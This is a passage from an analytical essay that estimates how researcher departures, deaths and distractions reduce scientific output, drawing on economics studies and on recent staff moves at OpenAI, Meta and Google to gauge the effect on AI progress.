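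Doctoral students were the exception. An early version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of local professors strongly affected how students turned out but had no effect on other professors. Students did not yet have a network outside their own university. Clarivate, a company that publishes citation data, draws the same contrast from Waldinger's 2010 paper on mathematicians. Damage to students' training takes years to appear, because the loss shows only when they would otherwise have been doing good research. It would hardly slow AI progress in the year after a group of researchers left, but it could well do so a decade later.

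Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of dismissing scientists with those of the Allied bombing of universities during the Second World War. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings and equipment. The dismissals reduced output in the long run, while the damage from bombing faded. Departments that had lost stars suffered far more than the rest, because stars attract other successful scientists.

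This is consistent with the finding that colleagues who stayed were unaffected. The remaining chemists could publish as much as before while the department's total output dropped, because the total no longer included papers by the people the government had expelled. If the department then had trouble attracting good successors, the total would stay down.

A department's loss can also be much greater than the world's. When an expelled chemist reached a British or American university, the old department lost the chemist entirely, but the field still benefited from the chemist's later work. World science lost the months or years that scientists spent fleeing and resettling, and the work of those who never got another post or didn't survive. Similarly, when a researcher moves between AI companies, the first company's loss is a poor guide to the field's.

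### Mathematicians who arrived from the Soviet Union

When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. This was in effect the reverse of the German case, in which talent left. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied what happened to the mathematicians already in the United States, comparing those whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work with those whose research overlapped less.

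American mathematicians whose areas overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The newcomers' work roughly filled the gap, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the total. If researchers simply added to a field's output, American mathematics would be expected to have grown.

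A likely reason is that the number of university posts and journal pages had not grown with the number of mathematicians. When posts are the limit, a new arrival pushes somebody else out. Somebody who leaves is replaced, so the field loses only the difference between that person's work and their replacement's. But the number of published papers is a poor measure of how much mathematics people understand, since better papers may replace worse ones in a fixed number of journal pages without changing the count.

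### Losing one person and losing many

Most of these results are compatible because the studies measured the output of different groups. People who worked closely with the missing scientist did worse for as long as the studies followed them, but colleagues who only shared an employer did not. The wider field recovered over about five years, largely through people from outside it, and moved in a somewhat different direction. Total output stayed down only in the German departments, many of which had lost several people at once.

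The effects of losing a group probably do last longer than those of losing one person. After one death, colleagues can take over the post and newcomers can take up the questions. When a fifth of a department goes, fewer colleagues are left to do so, and candidates have less reason to come. But the German case surely exaggerates the difference, because the law that dismissed the scientists also barred many of the best people who could have replaced them, and six years later the country was at war. A company that lost many researchers at once could still recruit from anywhere.

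The effect on collaborators is also harder to count for a group, because it depends on how many of them worked with each other. Suppose a hundred researchers leave, and each had ten regular partners who stay and who worked with none of the others. If each partner's output drops by 9%, as the number of patents did after an inventor's death, the total drop equals the work of ninety people, which nearly doubles the damage. If all the partners were among the hundred, nobody who stays has lost a partner, so there is no additional loss. The number of partners is invented, but real cases would fall somewhere between these extremes. A group whose members worked only with each other might be harder to replace, though, because nobody who knew their work well would remain.

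None of the studies covers the case Coelho asks about, in which many of the best people in a whole field permanently stop working in it. The German scientists mostly kept working elsewhere. The life scientists and inventors died one at a time, in fields with thousands of other members. Applying these percentages to a mass departure would mean extrapolating well beyond the data.

### From universities to AI companies

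Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or to fields where expensive equipment has drawn everyone into a few huge collaborations, such as particle physics. Frontier AI looks a lot like particle physics in this respect. Waldinger also cautions, in a summary of *Bombs, brains, and science* for the London School of Economics, that research now relies much more on expensive equipment than it did in the 1930s.

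Speed is one of the clearest differences between biology and AI research. A biologist may wait years for a grant, while an AI researcher can often see the result of an experiment within days or weeks. Patent data suggest that speed affects how soon the loss of an inventor shows. Jaravel and colleagues found that the effect of a death appeared gradually in technologies where inventions take a long time. Where inventors work faster, it appeared much sooner and still lasted.

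If everything in AI happened five times as fast as in the life sciences, collaborators' losses would become clear after seven to ten months instead of three or four years, and newcomers would need twelve months instead of five years to make up for them. The factor of five is only a guess, but with any factor of roughly that size, a one-year study would capture much of the loss and end just as the recovery was complete, while a three-year study would find far less damage.

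Larger teams mostly reduce the harm from losing one person. Hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, several of them usually understand any given part of it, and a manager can reassign the work the next day. Nobody can reassign work across a university field, so a dead scientist's questions go unstudied until someone happens to take them up. The closest match for a frontier AI team is the inventors' coworkers, who did slightly better after a death, but most of those inventors were not in charge of anything. A senior researcher who decides what two hundred others work on is more like the head of a laboratory, and *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* suggests that when such a person dies, their collaborators partly abandon the line of work. In a company, that could waste some of what it had already spent on the project, or free those people for something better.

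A departure is also less abrupt than a sudden death. Most people who resign have a few weeks to explain their unfinished work, and former colleagues may still be able to ask them how their old code was meant to run. This should make the loss smaller than the studies imply, especially in the first few months.

Secrecy makes the loss of an AI researcher harder to recover from. The outsiders who revived a subfield of biology could read everything the star had published, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can read their internal experiment records, so an outsider can't pick up a line of work where a departed researcher left it. Secrecy also means that companies often have to develop the same thing separately, so if one company's team breaks up, another may already have a working version. This duplication protects the field against trouble at a single company, but it protects much less if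 people leave all the companies at the same time, as Coelho assumes.

The shortage of compute can increase the harm from losing researchers as well as reduce it. A biologist who wanted to enter a subfield after its star scientist died needed a laboratory and a grant. Testing a new idea on a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, which only a few companies have. Nearly all the possible newcomers already work at those companies, so fewer people would be available for the kind of recovery that took place in the life sciences. This is probably the strongest reason to expect a group departure to do more harm in AI than the studies of deaths suggest.

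When one ordinary researcher leaves, however, scarce compute is a reason to expect less harm. A colleague uses the chips for another experiment, much as the next candidate takes a mathematician's vacant post, and the company loses only the difference in value between the two experiments. Losing someone with exceptional research taste would still do considerable harm.

Waldinger's four-to-one ratio between people and buildings is the figure here that applies least well to AI. A mathematician in 1944 could keep working at home after a bomb destroyed the department, but a frontier AI researcher can do very little without chips. His finding that departments recover faster from losing equipment than from losing people may apply better. If a company's compute grows fivefold a year, as the compute used in the largest training runs does, losing 10% of it sets the company back by only 24 days. Companies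 can't expand the supply of experienced researchers nearly as quickly.

The outsiders' best papers are a reason to doubt that losing the most eminent people always does the most damage. At an AI company, the leading researchers' ideas about what will work get most of the chips. When one of these researchers leaves, someone with a different idea may get to try it for the first time. This produced more of the most cited papers in the life sciences, but in AI it could just as easily produce a year of expensive failures. Nobody would know whether the new idea worked until most of that year was over.

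## Researchers who stayed but turned to other work

Economists can study a death or a dismissal by comparing output before and after it. Distraction is harder to study because it usually has no clear starting date. A scientist takes on a few more meetings each year, and nobody records when the research began to suffer. The best evidence comes from events that suddenly changed how scientists spent their time, such as winning a famous prize or a pandemic.

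### Winners of the Fields Medal

The Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, goes to two to four mathematicians under 40 every four years. Its founder, John Charles Fields, meant it partly as encouragement for further work. The prize money is only $15,000, but winners can expect better job offers and more research funding.

In *Prizes and Productivity* (2013), Borjas and Doran compared 47 Fields medallists with 43 contenders who had done similarly important work but missed out. They chose the contenders from the winners of six other major prizes, keeping those whose papers written while eligible for the medal had attracted the most citations per year. The comparison is fair partly because luck often decided who won. Oded Schramm missed the age limit for the 2002 medal by three weeks, and a younger collaborator of his won it in 2006.

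Before they turned 40, the winners and the contenders both published about 3.4 papers a year. After the medal, the winners' output fell by 24% relative to the contenders'. That figure excludes years in which a mathematician published nothing, and the winners had more of those years. The winners' papers also attracted fewer citations, and they took on slightly fewer students.

Many of the winners had changed subject. Borjas and Doran used the American Mathematical Society's 73 fields to identify papers outside both the fields that had made a mathematician's name and closely related ones. At first, these were about 5% of each group's papers. In later years the share rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the winners. A paper in an unfamiliar field took about 0.2 years longer to produce, which nearly doubles the usual gap between papers for someone who writes four a year.

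From these figures they estimated how much of the decline came from trying new subjects. The medal raised the share of papers in unfamiliar fields by about 15 percentage points, or 0.6 of four papers a year. At 0.2 extra years each, those papers took an extra 0.12 years of work annually, or 12% of the winner's time. If output is proportional to time, that accounts for 12 of the 24 percentage points. The calculation assumes this proportionality, so it isn't evidence for it. The rest of the decline may come from winners taking more leisure, which people tend to want more of when they become better off.

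Some of these moves still benefited science. After winning the Fields Medal, Stephen Smale began to study oscillators such as pendulums and springs, which physicists regarded as student exercises, and went on to build the mathematical foundation of chaos theory. But when measuring the progress of a single field, a researcher's move to another field counts as a loss, whatever they achieve there.

AI researchers who suddenly become rich have similar reasons to work less or follow their curiosity. They are less free to do so than a mathematics professor, because their employer decides how its chips are used, and a researcher who wants to try something very different may have to resign. Success can also increase output. Borjas and Doran point out that mathematicians don't need expensive equipment, whereas a prize in another science may bring in money for more research. They cite a study in which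 economists became more productive after winning the John Bates Clark Medal. An AI researcher whose last project went well may similarly get a larger share of the company's compute.

### Scientists during the pandemic

Myers, Tham and colleagues surveyed 4,535 professors and other heads of research projects in the United States and Europe in mid-April 2020, about a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic (*Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists*, 2020). Their average working week had fallen from 61.4 hours to 54.4. Time spent on research had fallen by 24%, but teaching, which is usually harder to postpone, had fallen by only 2%.

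The effects varied widely among scientists. Although 55% were working fewer hours, 18% were working more. Biologists and chemists, who need laboratories, lost 30–40% of their research time. Mathematicians, economists and computer scientists lost the least. Scientists with a child under five lost about 16 percentage points more than those without, and women lost about 4 points more than men in otherwise similar circumstances. ChemistryViews gives these last two figures as 17% and 5%, from the published version of the study.

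Myers and colleagues also asked the scientists to predict their output for 2020 and 2021. On average, the scientists expected the pandemic to reduce the number of their papers by 13%. That figure can't be compared directly with the 24% fall in research time, because it covers two years and the fall was measured over a few weeks. The researchers told each scientist to assume that the pandemic would last between one and eight more months, with an average of four. If research time stayed 24% down for five months and then recovered, the loss over two years would be only 5%. On that assumption, the scientists expected their output to fall by more than twice as much as their research time. Fear may have made their predictions too pessimistic, though, and some may have expected the disruption to outlast the pandemic.

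Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, repeated the survey and found that by January 2021 the average work week was only 2.2 hours shorter than before the pandemic. The effect on output was larger at earlier stages of research. Scientists who had not worked on COVID-19 published 9% fewer papers in 2020 than in 2019, submitted 15% fewer, and started 36% fewer new projects, or about one fewer per person than the usual three.

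New projects declined by about the same amount in nearly every field, including those that lost little research time in the spring, so closed laboratories can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues suspect that scientists get many of their new ideas from talking to people in person. In papers on subjects other than COVID-19, the share of coauthor pairs who had never published together before fell by about 5%. But teaching demands, stress and uncertainty also increased that year, and the surveys can't separate their effects.

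Meanwhile, journals were receiving more papers than ever. Submissions to the microbiology journal *mBio* rose from 1,440 in the six months before March 2020 to 1,777 in the next six, even though most laboratories were closed. Casadevall and Clark (2024), in *Estimating the productivity cost of administrative duties and work-related engagements*, found that the increase was still 13% after removing papers about COVID-19. They think scientists used the time saved on conference travel and administrative duties to write up old results.

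The backlog didn't last. *Immediate and longer-term impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific productivity* (Meirmans, Postma and colleagues, 2025) studied submissions to 25 journals in ecology and evolution. Submissions jumped by 11% at the start of the pandemic, then fell by about 13% a year relative to their earlier trend until the data ended in mid-2023. *The long shadow of COVID-19* (Rousseau, Garcia-Zorita and Sanz-Casado, 2025) found a similar pattern in most of the Western countries it covered, where output peaked in 2021 and declined over the next two years. Output kept growing in China and India. Cuts to university budgets may explain part of the decline.

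Output figures from 2020 alone could have wrongly suggested that closing laboratories makes scientists more productive. AI companies also have unfinished work to draw on, such as experiments whose results they haven't yet used and models they have trained but not released. If their researchers lost a lot of time, the next model might still come out on schedule and the one after that might be late. The damage would appear sooner than in ecology, where a project can take years, but some of it could still come after Coelho's twelve months.

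### Time spent on grant applications

Grant applications take up research time in ordinary years. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015), a survey of 195 astronomers and psychologists in the United States, found that an average proposal took 116 hours of the lead investigator's time and 55 hours of the co-investigators' time. A survey described in *Can't We Do Better?* found that researchers applying to Australia's main medical research funder spent an average of 38 days on a new proposal and 28 on a resubmission. If one person did all the work, a new proposal would take about a sixth of their working year.

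The time researchers spend applying for grants depends largely on the funder's rules. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports that applicants to a small Australian scheme with short forms spent about seven days on each proposal. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) estimates that applying for and awarding grants in the United Kingdom costs 13% of the money awarded, with applicants bearing 89% of that cost. Only 11% of the people the researchers contacted replied, so the figure is approximate.

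In a 1948 satire by the physicist Leo Szilard, a rich man complains that science is progressing too fast. The narrator advises him to set up a foundation that gives out research grants. The best scientists would leave their laboratories to sit on its committees, and everyone else would choose safe problems sure to produce publishable results.

Still, a scientist who spends a month on a proposal doesn't necessarily lose a month of research. Applicants may have to think through their experiments anyway, and some say that writing a proposal improves their ideas. But von Hippel and von Hippel found no relationship between the time spent on a proposal and its chance of success. Many of the hours may have been worth little, although weaker applicants may have spent longer to improve their chances, which could hide a benefit of the extra time.

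### What interruptions cost

The popular claim that office workers need 23 minutes to recover from an interruption comes from Gloria Mark, who studies how people use computers at work. Her university, UC Irvine (2016), wrote in a notice about a magazine article that people typically take 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to their work after someone interrupts them.

*The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008), a set of slides, describes a study in which observers followed 36 office workers for about three days each and timed everything they did. When the workers resumed an interrupted task on the same day, they did so after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and had usually worked on about two other projects in the meantime. Many people misunderstand this figure, which measures time away from the task, not the time needed to concentrate again. The workers may have spent most of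 the 23 minutes on other useful work.

The popular reading can't be right. The workers spent about ten and a half minutes on one project before they switched or somebody interrupted them, which comes to about 45 switches in an eight-hour day. If they had lost 23 minutes of concentration each time, the total would have been more than 17 hours a day. They also caused 44% of the interruptions themselves, for instance by checking their email. The workers did say that returning to a task was hard, but the study didn't measure that difficulty.

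In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) tried to measure the effect of interruptions in a laboratory. They asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager answering three batches of twelve emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question, such as how many hot dogs a party of 240 would need.

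The participants took 22.8 minutes to deal with the emails when nobody interrupted them and about 20.5 minutes when somebody did, not counting the time they spent on the interruptions. When interrupted, they made no more errors and were just as polite, though their messages were slightly shorter. Their reported stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale. Mark and colleagues think people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose.

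So the interruptions apparently took up no time beyond their own length and did little harm to the quality of the work. This may not hold for research. Each batch lasted only about twenty minutes, and people may not be able to keep up the faster pace for weeks. Typing errors in an email also don't measure whether someone would have noticed a strange result in an experiment. A researcher who is rushing may finish the same number of experiments but choose worse ones. That loss of quality would matter most at a frontier company, and none of these studies measured it.

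### Two episodes at OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI gave its entire staff a week off. Firstpost, citing Wired, reported that many had been working 80 hours a week and that executives would keep working. According to Gizmodo, the stated purpose was to let people "recharge", but the break came during Meta's campaign to hire OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the model would have come out a week earlier without the break, and OpenAI might not know either. Training runs can continue while most people are on holiday, and tired people may work better after a rest. Several researchers were also leaving for Meta around the same time, so any delay could have come from the break, the departures or both.

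Any effect would be too small to detect. Epoch AI's index of AI ability has recently risen by about 0.3 points a week. If all frontier progress had stopped for that week, the index would have ended up about 0.3 points lower, which is far less than it rises when a company releases a major new model.

On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier to strong reviews, and Altman wanted more people working on ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that the memo called for a "surge", and Gizmodo mentions temporary transfers between teams. The company delayed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*,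 the reassigned staff were to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions.

The memo also said that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it had beaten Gemini 3 in the company's own tests, according to Goldman (2025), *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Given those results, the model must have been nearly finished when people changed teams, so it should not be credited to the code red.

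The code red didn't have a clear beginning either. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, OpenAI had already declared a "code orange" over the quality of ChatGPT, so some people had probably changed priorities before December. It also isn't obvious whether the shift took effort away from frontier progress or added to it. Most of the delayed projects were new products, and much of the work that replaced them was also on products, where an improvement such as a faster chatbot may please users without making it more capable.

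The episode illustrates how a company chooses which projects to postpone when it needs more people for something urgent. OpenAI moved people off advertising and shopping agents. Those projects might have earned a lot of money, but delaying them by a few months would hardly have slowed the next model.

### Whether output falls in proportion to lost time

Suppose a researcher spends one day setting up an experiment and reading the results of the last one, then waits five days while it runs. If the researcher loses a fifth of their working time, the one day of work takes a day and a quarter, so each cycle takes six and a quarter days instead of six. The number of experiments falls by only 4%. The same is true if the five days are spent in a queue for chips.

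The example leaves out what the researcher does during those five days. Someone who spends them reading papers that turn out not to matter can give up that time without much harm. But a researcher who runs several experiments at once and never waits for any of them would lose the full 20%. The company loses less than the researcher if a colleague uses the chips in the meantime.

Some hours of a researcher's attention matter far more than others. Suppose a sixty-day training run goes wrong on a Friday evening, and the one person who would recognise the problem is too busy to look until Monday evening. Fixing it on Friday might have taken an hour, but the delay wastes three days on the company's largest cluster, or 5% of the run. It would be worse to approve a flawed recipe and discover the flaw only after two months of training. Companies have good reason to guard against such mistakes with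 automatic alarms, saved copies of the model, and more than one person on duty, so a single distracted employee should rarely cause one.

In ordinary research, too, some hours matter more than others, especially the few spent planning and choosing hypotheses, which Owen's interviewees stressed. Losing an hour of debugging delays one project by about an hour, but losing an hour that would have gone to choosing the project could waste a month. As AI agents take over more of the coding, each lost hour may therefore set research back further.

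People can protect time for their most important work if they know what it is. A manager with too many meetings may still make time to decide which model to train. But the pandemic surveys suggest that people don't always do this, because scientists cut back on research before teaching, and on new projects before existing ones. They protected the work with the nearest deadline, which isn't always the most valuable. At an AI company, the nearest deadline is often the next release, so exploratory research would probably suffer first.

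If researchers lost a few hours a week for a month or two, output would probably fall by less than the share of time lost, since they could drop minor tasks and work during time they would otherwise spend waiting. If everyone at the frontier companies lost a fifth of their time for a year, they would soon run out of minor tasks to drop, and research output would more likely fall by about a fifth. The effect on new ideas could be larger. The 36% drop in new projects during 2020 far exceeded any measured drop in working hours that year, although the pandemic disrupted much more than people's time.

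## Departures from OpenAI, Meta's hiring and Google's losses

OpenAI, Meta and Google have each lost or gained well-known researchers within a short time, and what they released before and afterwards is public. These cases are more relevant to Coelho's question than the deaths of biologists because they involve the companies it is about. But they are much worse as experiments, because the moves were not accidental and the companies changed in many other ways at the same time.

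### Three waves of departures from OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. About a dozen colleagues left around the same time, including several who had worked on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had presented that May. They founded Anthropic in 2021.

GPT-3 came out 15 months after GPT-2, but GPT-4 took almost 34 months more, appearing in March 2023. GPT-4 also needed far more compute, which could explain the longer wait even without the loss of the team. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, or 67 times as many. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a 67-fold increase takes log 67 / log 5 = 2.6 years, or 31 months. On that trend, GPT-4 was due around the end of 2022. The model was roughly on time, since OpenAI finished training it in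 August 2022 and then spent months testing it.

This check can miss a lot, because a company that has lost good researchers can still buy chips. If the people who left would have found a way to train the same model with half the compute, the release dates wouldn't show that loss. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are also among the models used to estimate the fivefold trend, so some agreement is expected.

The second episode was a threatened mass departure. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Altman was back within five days. The clearest delay was to the GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots, which OpenAI had promised for November but opened in January.

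The following March, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 for first place on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. OpenAI regained the lead in April with an updated version of GPT-4. But Anthropic must have begun work on Claude 3 well before the crisis, and five lost days can't explain much of a gap that opened four months later.

Three of OpenAI's founders left in 2024. Andrej Karpathy left in February and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, in May, and John Schulman moved to Anthropic in August. On 25 September, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a vice-president of research, Barret Zoph, all announced that they were leaving.

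OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, thirteen days before Murati resigned. It announced a much stronger one, o3, in December. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, a shorter gap than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the month Murati resigned, partly because of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also had setbacks. A large model code-named Orion, reportedly intended as GPT-5, ran late and came out as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a lukewarm reception. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 took the lead in several rankings, and OpenAI declared its code red on 1 December. Gemini 3 came out fourteen months after the September 2024 resignations. If losses in AI build up five times as fast as they did among the biologists' coauthors, they should become visible after seven to ten months, so the timing is consistent with a connection.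 But Google had plenty of chips and had been improving its models for two years, which could also explain its lead.

### What Meta's hiring bought

Meta's hiring campaign can help test whether gaining researchers speeds up a lab's progress. In April 2025 the company released Llama 4, which disappointed many users. An experimental version had ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

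At the end of June, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named eleven researchers who had joined it. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from a smaller company. The Wall Street Journal reported that by August Meta had hired more than fifty people for its AI work, including over twenty from OpenAI and at least thirteen from Google.

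At least three of the researchers Meta hired left within weeks, two of them to return to OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch, who had co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines with Murati and others, joined Meta in October 2025 and left the following September. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had put off leaving until the company launched Muse, its new family of models. Meta was still hiring from the same small group of researchers. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz, who joined in August 2026, had previously gone from OpenAI to Thinking Machines and back to OpenAI.

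Meta's results came slowly at first and then quickly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) describes the release of 2 September 2026 as the fourth Muse Spark model in five months, so the first must have appeared around April. The ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and combines the results into an index. Only two models, both from Anthropic, scored higher. Meta did slightly better six weeks later. Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) reports a score of 56 for Muse Wonder Full, three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

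By November, Meta compared less favorably with Google. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives the standard Muse Wonder 44 points. Twelve days earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Google's best model 59.

Part of this drop comes from a change in the index. Artificial Analysis had just introduced a new version, in which private test sets or held-out answers make up 60% of the score. Companies can't tune their models to questions they have never seen, so a model that did well mainly on familiar tests would drop. The standard Muse Wonder may also be weaker than Muse Wonder Full. Raw scores from different months can't be compared, but a model's rank and its distance from other models on the same day can. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 57 points in June and 30 at the end of September, presumably because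 the tests had become harder.

Meta took about nine months to get from its hiring campaign to a first model and about fourteen to reach third place, which it didn't hold for long. A company with plenty of chips can apparently get from far behind to close behind in little more than a year after hiring some fifty experienced people. But Meta might have managed without them, since it was also spending heavily on data centres throughout. Two Chinese developers, Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax, caught up without a hiring campaign like Meta's. They had the sixth- and eighth-best models on 7 June 2026, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis' scores.

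Poor management may also have wasted some of the talent Meta paid for. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes open anger in a unit of 6,500 people, where managers had assigned elite engineers to label data. Even the chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". In October Meta parted ways with the start-up Virtue AI, and a spokesperson said the arrangement hadn't worked out as planned (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). The placings don't show whether Meta would have done better by managing the same researchers well, or whether its models depended little on either the researchers or their management.

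### Shazeer and Jumper leave Google

Noam Shazeer was one of eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. He left Google in 2021, frustrated that it wouldn't release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded Character.AI. Google brought him back in 2024 by licensing the start-up's technology for a reported $2.7 billion, and he became one of the technical leaders of Gemini. On 18 June 2026 he announced that he was going to OpenAI.

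John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic the next day. Jumper had led the work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and had shared a Nobel prize for it with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. While Shazeer worked on the design of Google's main language models, Jumper had mostly continued to work on proteins, though he was interested in using language models for science, according to Kahn (2026) in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. Losing Jumper could therefore do a great deal of harm to Google's biology research but have almost no effect on Gemini's next benchmark scores.

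Google had begun to slip well before June. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place in Artificial Analysis' index when it came out in February. MEO Advisors put it fourth on 7 June, eleven days before Shazeer's announcement, behind two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI. Kahn writes in Fortune that Google's models were often outside the top five in other rankings. Current and former employees also told him that the company was bureaucratic and averse to risk. Shazeer is thought to have made much the same complaint in an anonymous memo before he left the first time.

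Google's record after Shazeer left is mixed. In May, Google had announced that Gemini 3.5 Pro would be generally available in June. It then released no proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class until Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, more than seven months after the last one. This delay of at least three months, around the time a technical leader left, is the best sign in this case that something went wrong. But June was nearly over when Shazeer announced his move, so either the model was already late or Google had decided to wait for Gemini 4. He may have lost interest earlier, but nobody outside the company would know.

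Gemini 4 Argon scored the same as GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Google back among the top three companies. But when the new index appeared on 27 October, Argon was only sixth, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon entered in first place, one point above Claude Opus 5.5. Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed it third, behind new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

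Four months after losing two of its most famous researchers, Google had the highest-scoring model in the index, though only selected users could try it at first. This is weak evidence that Google didn't need them, because work on Gemini 4 almost certainly began while Shazeer was still one of its leaders, and Google kept everything he had contributed. 钛媒体's *谷歌一夜蒸发15000亿，只因失去了两个人*, an article on a Chinese technology site, repeats industry gossip that he found a deeply buried bug after his return, and that fixing it made Gemini's training much more efficient. If the story is true, Google kept the fix when he left but lost whatever he would have found next. That loss would show up in the models of 2027, if at all.

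### How much Alphabet's shares fell, and why

US stock markets were closed for a public holiday on Friday 19 June, so investors could first react to Jumper's move on Monday 22 June. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 7% during the day and closed 5.08% lower. Kim (2026), in *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers*, puts the loss in market value at $225 billion. That is about right, since *Stock Market Update* (2026) reports a fall of $18.68 per share and Alphabet has around 12 billion shares. Reuters gave a higher figure, more than $256 billion, in a report published while the shares were down 6%.

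Amazon's shares fell 4.75% the same day, Microsoft's 3.18% and Meta's 2.32%, although none of these companies had just lost a Nobel laureate. Headlines blamed Google's fall on the two researchers' departures, but the Reuters report *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (Chauhan and Dikshit, 2026) quotes a fund manager who described the day's declines as a broader pullback caused by anxiety over spending on AI infrastructure.

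The method used in studies of scientists' deaths gives a rough idea of how much the departures could have mattered. Alphabet fell by 5.1%, compared with an average of 3.4% for the three companies. The difference is 1.7 percentage points, or about $74 billion.

Alphabet's stake in SpaceX also lost value that day. Alphabet owns about 5% of SpaceX, according to Kaohoon International's *Alphabet Sinks 5% Following AI Talent Loss and SpaceX Investment Decline*, and SpaceX shares dropped by 16%. A Fortune headline put the fall in SpaceX's value at $400 billion. If all of that came on the Monday, Alphabet's stake lost about $20 billion, which leaves a little over $50 billion of Alphabet's loss to be explained by the researchers' departures and everything else.

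The result depends heavily on which companies Alphabet is compared with. Before allowing for SpaceX, the loss left over is $15 billion if the comparison is with Amazon alone and about $120 billion if it is with Meta alone. The other companies may have fallen partly because of the news about Google, in which case the amount subtracted is too large. On the other hand, Quartz (2026) mentions another source of pressure on Alphabet, an interview published the day before in which Microsoft's chief executive described AI as increasingly a commodity.

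Shazeer's announcement by itself seems to have had little effect on Google's share price. *Google VP of Engineering Noam Shazeer Resigns From Tech Giant* (Raghunath, 2026) puts the shares at $364 on 17 June, the day before the announcement. Quartz's figures for Monday imply that they had closed at about $368 on the Thursday. If investors thought that losing a leader of Gemini was a disaster, they did not react until Monday, four days after the announcement.

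Even $50 billion would be an oddly high price for two people's research, at more than eighteen times what Google reportedly paid in the deal that brought Shazeer back. More likely, investors took the resignations as news about the company. One analyst told Quartz that the resignations raised the concern that Google was "losing the war for talent". Employees know things about a company's prospects that shareholders don't, so when two leave in two days, shareholders may reasonably wonder what they know. The share price can fall for that reason even if the resignations don't make the next model any worse.

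Analysts were divided. Morningstar, an investment research firm, kept its fair value estimate at $433 a share. It argued in *Alphabet* that the company still had its own chips, data centres and products, and that it could earn money by selling compute to Anthropic. A month later, an index of the seven largest technology companies fell 4.8% in a single day after Alphabet published its results (Fortune, 2026). Worries about spending could evidently move these shares about as much as the loss of two scientists supposedly had.

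### Why these cases measure so little

If the 2024 departures reduced OpenAI's research output by 10% for a year, they would have delayed its next big model by about five weeks. The gaps between its numbered models have ranged from eight months to almost three years, so a five-week delay would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Rankings are also unstable. First place in Artificial Analysis' index went from Anthropic to Google and back to Anthropic in the three weeks after 27 October 2026.

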